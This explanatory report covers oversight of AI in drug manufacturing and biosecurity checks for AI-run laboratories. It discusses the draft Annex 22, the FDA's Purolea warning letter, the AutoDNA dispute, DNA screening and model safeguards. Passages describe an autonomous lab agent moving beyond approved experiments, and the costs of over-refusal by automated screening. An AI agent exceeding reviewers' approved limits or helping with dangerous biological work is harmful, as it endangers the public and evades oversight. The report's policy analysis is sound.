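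Suppliers don't always cooperate with auditors. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector who leads the drafting of Annex 22. Alstrup described a good clinical practice inspection of a large drug company that had never validated a critical electronic system because it had accepted its cloud supplier's assurances. The supplier then refused to deal with auditors, and the dispute delayed approval of the medicine by four months. The same could easily happen to a sponsor that rents an AI agent.

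A new use can invalidate the tests even if the model stays the same. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations in drug manufacturing. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but staff also used it at a packaging site. It relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing from the packaging site's deviations, so it rated all of them as low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high.

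Quality staff had approved each rating, and each had looked plausible. Someone noticed the pattern only after comparing several months of ratings across sites. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account, without figures, but it shows why the draft calls for tests on every subgroup and why checking outputs one at a time can miss a consistent error.

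The draft allows a factory to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The factory must then define that person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform, and keep records of the reviews. For critical work, the person may have to check every output. People at Bhandari's client did check every output, so the monitoring would also have had to cover patterns across many decisions.

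### Exclusion or limits set by risk?

The consultation closed in October 2025, and EMA reports that the draft received about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. ISPE (2025), an association for pharmaceutical engineering, asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications when a manufacturer has evaluated them rigorously and can justify the risk. It argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk, and that the draft never defines "direct impact". ISPE preferred a graduated approach such as FDA's credibility framework.

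ISPE also wanted to delete most of the detail on keeping test data separate from development, because it considered those rules hard to apply. Deleting it would weaken one of the draft's better protections.

McGhee's summary of Alstrup's talk, which isn't an official position, lists three options that the drafting group was debating: keep the exclusion, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails. (Guardrails are controls around a model, such as software that blocks certain outputs.)

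There is a good case for excluding language models from regulated work. One wrong decision can affect every tablet in a batch, and patients can't tell that a tablet contains the wrong dose. Language models may give a confident answer when they lack the information to support it. Human review is a doubtful remedy because of automation bias. Alstrup noted that people become less vigilant when the AI is usually right. An inspector can also enforce a simple exclusion without judging whether a company's guardrails are good enough.

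Those who want limits based on risk can reply that the draft is wrong to base them on whether a model's outputs vary. A camera model that misses the same kind of crack every time is consistent but still harmful. An agent whose answers vary may do very little harm if staff still check every batch themselves and treat its warnings as an extra. People's judgements vary too, and factories manage that with training, procedures and supervision.

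McGhee reports that the drafting group has considered focusing on uses where an error would have a high impact and be hard to detect. This distinction is more useful. If an agent copies a temperature into a batch record, ordinary software can catch a mistake by comparing the number with the sensor's file. But if the agent wrongly decides that a deviation needs no investigation, there may be nothing to alert anyone to the mistake.

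Limits based on risk are better in principle, but they only work if manufacturers can measure the risk. Few could currently produce evidence of that risk for a long task on a model that the supplier keeps changing. It would therefore be reasonable to keep the exclusion as the default for decisions whose errors are hard to detect, and to allow exceptions for manufacturers that present test results for a fixed version of the model.

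EMA seems to be moving towards limits based on risk. In a May 2026 interview, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, said the drafters had to decide whether to shift the focus from a model's type to its impact and how to reduce the risks (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

EMA then held a workshop on the subject, with an open session for experts on 30 June and a closed session for the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop's questions, including whether guardrails can reliably stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and how they could stay effective when the underlying model changes. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers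 from industry associations, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to be public yet. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of giving the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Bhandari described Annex 22 as still a consultation draft on 4 November, and no final version appears to exist as of early December. Regulators have therefore proposed the exclusion, but it is not in force.

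### The Purolea warning letter

The US FDA has already applied its ordinary GMP rules to a company that relied on AI agents. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is an FDA warning letter dated 2 April to a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, which FDA had inspected the previous October. Dechert's account of a company that blamed its AI tool for a missed requirement is based on this letter.

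The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standard instructions for making each batch. FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

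Purolea had also distributed products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators raised this, the owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her.

FDA did not forbid Purolea to use AI. The company had already stopped making drugs, and FDA wrote that if it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who concluded that FDA objected to the lack of review, not to the use of AI for drafting.

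The company's use of AI was one of many failings. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The company didn't test each batch for harmful microbes or review batch records before release, and it didn't adequately test its ingredients. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes without FDA approval. Better AI-written documents would not have fixed most of these problems, and the letter doesn't establish that the agents' work harmed anyone.

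The case reveals a weakness in the distinction between critical and non-critical uses. A specification determines which products a company considers fit to sell, even though drafting one sounds like clerical work. If an agent writes the wrong limit and nobody corrects it, the agent has in effect made a critical decision.

It also shows that reviewers need knowledge of their own. Reviewers who check an AI-written procedure line by line may catch a false statement, but they will notice a missing requirement only if they already know the rules or compare the procedure with an independent list. Richardson thought that nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. FDA recommended that the company hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production.

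Drapeau proposes testing the reviewer and the AI system together, much as factories already test staff and equipment together for sterile production. Staff carry out the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine, and if microbes grow, the equipment, the staff or both have failed. For AI, the factory would check whether a reviewer under realistic time pressure notices an invented reference, an altered fact or an unsupported explanation of a deviation. The result would apply only to that person, system, version and task, and the factory would have to reassess it whenever one of them changed. At Purolea, a useful test would have been to give the reviewer a procedure that left out process validation.

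## How are AI-run biology experiments checked for misuse and accidents?

An AI agent can pass every validation test, leave a complete record and still carry out an experiment that nobody should run. Suppose a customer asks an automated laboratory to make a microbe more harmful to people. The robots begin because the liquids fit their wells, the temperatures stay within limits and a simulation shows no errors. Even if the work finishes without an accident, the laboratory then holds a microbe that could harm people outside the building.

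Turner quotes a commentary by James Zou of Stanford University, which *Nature* published with the AutoDNA paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them.

Operational safety fails if a robot arm drops a sealed tube. Biosafety means preventing accidents and unintended exposure in biological work, so it also fails if the tube contains a live virus and a technician breathes it in. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge, and it fails if someone takes the tube to hurt people.

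Biosecurity is hard to automate because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same work can help or harm. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) write that the materials and technology for legitimate research and for weapons often overlap. Software that looks only at pump commands can't tell a vaccine team from an attacker, so someone has to ask who wants the experiment, what it is for and what it would produce.

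### The dispute over AutoDNA

In *Nature*'s news report on AutoDNA, synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people set up the operation and are then out of the loop: "You can't keep track of it." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with more guardrails, including explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and the ability to monitor and pause an experiment in progress.

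Even with this reply, most of the objection stands. A person "in the loop" may be helping with the run or reviewing the experiment for misuse, and these are separate jobs. Someone who changes a box of pipette tips during a run has no particular reason to ask what the DNA is for, and AutoDNA works too fast for anyone to judge the purpose of each step. A review for misuse therefore has to happen before the run and cover the whole experiment, including its expected product. If the agent later changes the goal or the materials, the reviewer needs to check the experiment again.

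The paper doesn't show that AutoDNA would let a novice do dangerous work. Turner notes that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and that the researchers didn't measure how much AutoDNA would help an untrained user.

Evidence on whether language models help novices with biology tasks is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access got slightly further through the intermediate steps. According to a later analysis, such studies understate the risk. In another study, of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

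The gap between those results matters for automated laboratories because they replace bench work with work at a keyboard. If clumsy pipetting held the novices back, a robot could remove that obstacle, but a study of people working by hand can't show how much the robot would help. Turner therefore wants evaluations of the complete system, including whether its screening recognises risky requests and classifies them correctly. Testers could check the screening without any dangerous material by using harmless experiments that the laboratory has agreed to treat as prohibited.

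### Six places to check

The table is current as of early December 2026. "No specific rule" means there appears to be no rule written for that purpose. General laws on biological weapons, terrorism and exports still apply in all three places.

| Safeguard | Who carries it out | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards and vetted access | AI developers | Mostly voluntary | The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks | Voluntary, with government testing by agreement |
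| Customer checks at remote laboratories | The laboratory's operator | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Review of proposed experiments for misuse | Researchers, institutions, funders and, in the US, an independent body | Condition of federal funding | Mainly a condition of funding, and national rules vary | Mainly a condition of funding |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers and screening services | Condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Proposed, not yet law | Voluntary guidance |
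| Institutional biosafety review | Biosafety committees and employers | Condition of federal funding, plus binding rules for listed pathogens and toxins | Binding | Binding |
| Authorisation records | Laboratories and suppliers | Eight years for DNA suppliers under the new policy, with no specific rule for agents | Written risk assessments, with no specific rule for agents | Written risk assessments, with no specific rule for agents |

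*Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that US oversight mainly covers federally funded research and leaves gaps elsewhere. A start-up that pays for its own robots may have few of the duties of a university with a federal grant.

### Model developers and vetted access

The first check comes when someone asks a model for help. Developers can leave sensitive data out of training, block certain requests and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a classification of these safeguards and stresses that they need support from measures outside the AI companies.

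Blocking alone is a crude safeguard because the blocked abilities are often useful. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important early step in developing medicines. Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Anthropic had not made this ability generally available in its most capable model. With vetted access, a developer opens such abilities only to users whose identity and work it has checked. Steph Guerra of RAND, a research organisation, proposes the same for data, so that the datasets most open to misuse go to legitimate scientists.

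In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases, between December and August, of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. It didn't treat the cases as proof of an imminent threat. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved researchers who wanted help with work that enhances dangerous viruses. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, and concluded that protecting such content requires evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

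Developers in the United States decide how strict their own safeguards are, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes those on leading models as mostly voluntary. Developers' controls also cover only the models they host. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. No company checks who uses a model that anyone can download, so later checks cannot rely on developers' controls.

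### Customer checks at remote laboratories

A remote laboratory sells experiments to customers who may never visit. Its operator can confirm who the customer is, whether the customer's institution knows about the project, and whether the request fits that institution's work. If an AI agent submits the request, the operator also needs a named person who is responsible for it and can be contacted.

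The laboratory operator is well placed to check experiments because it sees both the planned procedure and the materials, while a DNA supplier normally sees only the order. Yet this safeguard has the least legal backing. *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still listed guardrails for automated science as a research topic. The new American policy on DNA orders requires suppliers to verify their customers but appears not to extend that duty to laboratories that sell experiments.

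### Review before the experiment runs

Reviewers already have methods for judging a proposal, such as NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks*. It uses a series of questions about how likely large-scale harm is and how bad it would be. Each "yes" indicates more risk. The guidance covers accidental release, deliberate release and misuse of the published findings, so a single review can consider both accidents and misuse.

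In the United States, a policy dated 20 July 2026 requires some of this review for federally funded research. It bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, its term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, a committee at the researcher's institution must review any project that might meet that definition, and so must a second body independent of both the institution and the funder's staff. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that investigators must also keep checking whether their work has moved into a restricted category.

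Much of this system is still being built. Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Institutions have until about mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, each with at least five experts in the life sciences, according to a timetable from the software vendor Granted AI.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign or other "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

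The line between designing an experiment and running it is clear when a scientist finishes a design, applies for a grant and waits months for the money. In an automated laboratory, an agent can finish a design and send it to the instruments in the same minute. The laboratory therefore needs to keep each new design from reaching the instruments until a reviewer has approved it or ordinary software has confirmed that it falls within an approved class.

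An approved project can also move beyond what reviewers approved, because the agent chooses each experiment based on the results of the previous one. The investigator's duty to keep checking was written for people who know which experiments they have recently run. An investigator whose agent ran 200 experiments over the weekend will need software that pauses the experiments when they approach a limit the reviewers set.

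### Screening DNA orders

Ordering synthetic DNA is how a digital design becomes a physical molecule, so the sale is a natural place for a check. A screening service compares the ordered sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks the customer. If either check raises a concern, a person investigates before the supplier ships the order. Researchers have found that screening can miss some dangerous sequences, so other checks are needed too.

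On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy that replaces the 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report orders that raise concerns. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy a workable system with real penalties.

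Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will set the standards and test the screening services. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that commits a violation can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

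For automated laboratories, the most important part of the American policy covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site. These machines must block any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. AutoDNA made its own strands, so no outside supplier received an order to screen. It is in Shanghai, outside the policy's reach, but the requirement is the right model for any laboratory where an agent can print DNA, because the block doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

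The present policy does not cover private laboratories and companies that take no federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost. In June, scientists, former officials and AI company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an *Open Letter* (2026), published by GEN, calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and major American suppliers support such legislation. A law would also last longer than the present policy, which a future administration can revise.

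The European Commission included DNA screening in its proposed Biotech Act, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) notes, but the proposal is not binding. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening so they can keep selling to American customers.

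### Biosafety committees and the records they need

An institutional biosafety committee decides what containment an experiment needs and whether the staff can run it safely. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the most dangerous pathogens. In the EU and the UK, laws on genetically modified microorganisms and on workers' exposure to infectious material apply to both private and public laboratories. The Health and Safety Executive enforces these laws in the UK.

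In the United States, the main duties are conditions of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The current guidelines, which date back nearly 50 years, cover genetically engineered material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes paperwork for low-risk research. According to an NIH comparison (2026), laboratories would have to report confirmed or possible infections of staff, releases that could endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest biosafety levels. The comment period closed on 19 October, and no final version appears to exist yet.

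These committees are used to asking who is trained, who wears a respirator, and who cleans up a spill. For a robotic laboratory, they also need to ask what the machines do with an open container when an instrument jams overnight, and who is close enough to respond.

Whoever approves an experiment should record the requester, the reviewer, the reasons and the exact version of the protocol. The audit trail described earlier can hold this record, but an ordinary one may show only that somebody clicked "approve". King warns that an intruder who gains control of a self-driving laboratory could subtly change temperatures or concentrations. The fingerprint check on approved protocols, described earlier, could also help guard against this.

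### Accidents first or misuse first?

Most policy on AI and biology focuses on attackers. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have a long, well-documented history in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI is likely to create more chances for accidents by increasing both the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it.

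GovAI is especially concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers with no biosafety staff. They mean no harm but may handle dangerous material outside the usual rules. An AI agent could enlarge this group by supplying technical knowledge without the safety habits people normally learn with it.

GovAI proposes four measures to begin with:

- require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities
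- set up a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology
- have insurers, funders and investors take biosafety into account
- write containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions that halt an experiment for review

The argument for putting misuse first is that its worst outcome would be so severe. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the cost and skill needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century and that AI will speed up the decline. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The survey measured the experts' concern and does not show how often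 anyone tries to develop one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two sides can look at the same facts and disagree. Suppose 100 laboratory accidents a year each injure one person, and an attack would injure 100,000. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, attacks would injure an average of 1,000 people a year, ten times as many as accidents. If the chance is 0.05 per cent, the average is 50, half as many as accidents. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack well enough to choose between these two figures. An accident with a pathogen that spreads could also injure far more than one person, which would strengthen GovAI's case.

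The disagreement is smaller in practice, because GovAI describes biosafety as a foundation, not a substitute for measures against catastrophic attacks. Many safeguards serve both purposes. For example, a locked freezer with a list of authorised users prevents theft and keeps untrained people away from the samples.

Checks for misuse and checks for accidents conflict over openness. Publishing accidents helps people learn from them, which is the purpose of GovAI's register, but defences against attackers sometimes depend on secrecy. For example, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through. A register could address this conflict by publishing the causes of accidents and restricting details that would mainly help an attacker.

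A laboratory that does ordinary work with harmless DNA should spend most of its daily safety effort on preventing accidents. But it should check for misuse before an experiment begins and reject the experiment if it finds any, because producing a weapon is unacceptable however carefully it is contained.

### What wrongly refused work costs

Each of these checks will sometimes stop a legitimate experiment. The clearest published figure comes from the US, where NIH suspended funding for 40 projects in July 2025 while the government worked out its policy on dangerous research (Reason, 2025). About half of them concern a single slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen.

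Some of the 40 paused projects may deserve suspension. The projects were to stay paused until NIH set its detailed requirements, so even those that pass will have lost more than a year. No comparable figure appears to be public for DNA orders or for requests to automated laboratories.

Vague rules hold back more legitimate research, because an institution that could lose its funding for five years has good reason to refuse anything doubtful. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR's official page, states that the policy isn't meant to impede basic or applied research. But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter rules, told reporters it could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

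Automated screening can flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a remote laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year and one is dangerous. If its screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 200 harmless requests and at most one dangerous one. If the laboratory automatically refuses every flagged request, about 200 teams lose a harmless experiment. If a biosafety expert instead spends two hours reviewing each request, the reviews will take about 400 hours a year and briefly delay the experiments.

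Those 200 teams would not be a random sample. King argues that controls should depend on the risk of the work, not just its field or terminology. A filter triggered by disease names will mostly block people trying to cure those diseases. Checks on institutions favour large universities over small companies and independent scientists. These smaller players are often the newcomers GovAI wants to bring under supervision, and refusing them outright may send them somewhere without it.

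Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include having more than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, and having 90 per cent of suppliers give correct results in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, but they set no numerical target for this. A laboratory could measure how its own screening affects access by recording every refusal, letting the customer appeal to a person, and publishing how many refusals the appeals overturned and how long they took.
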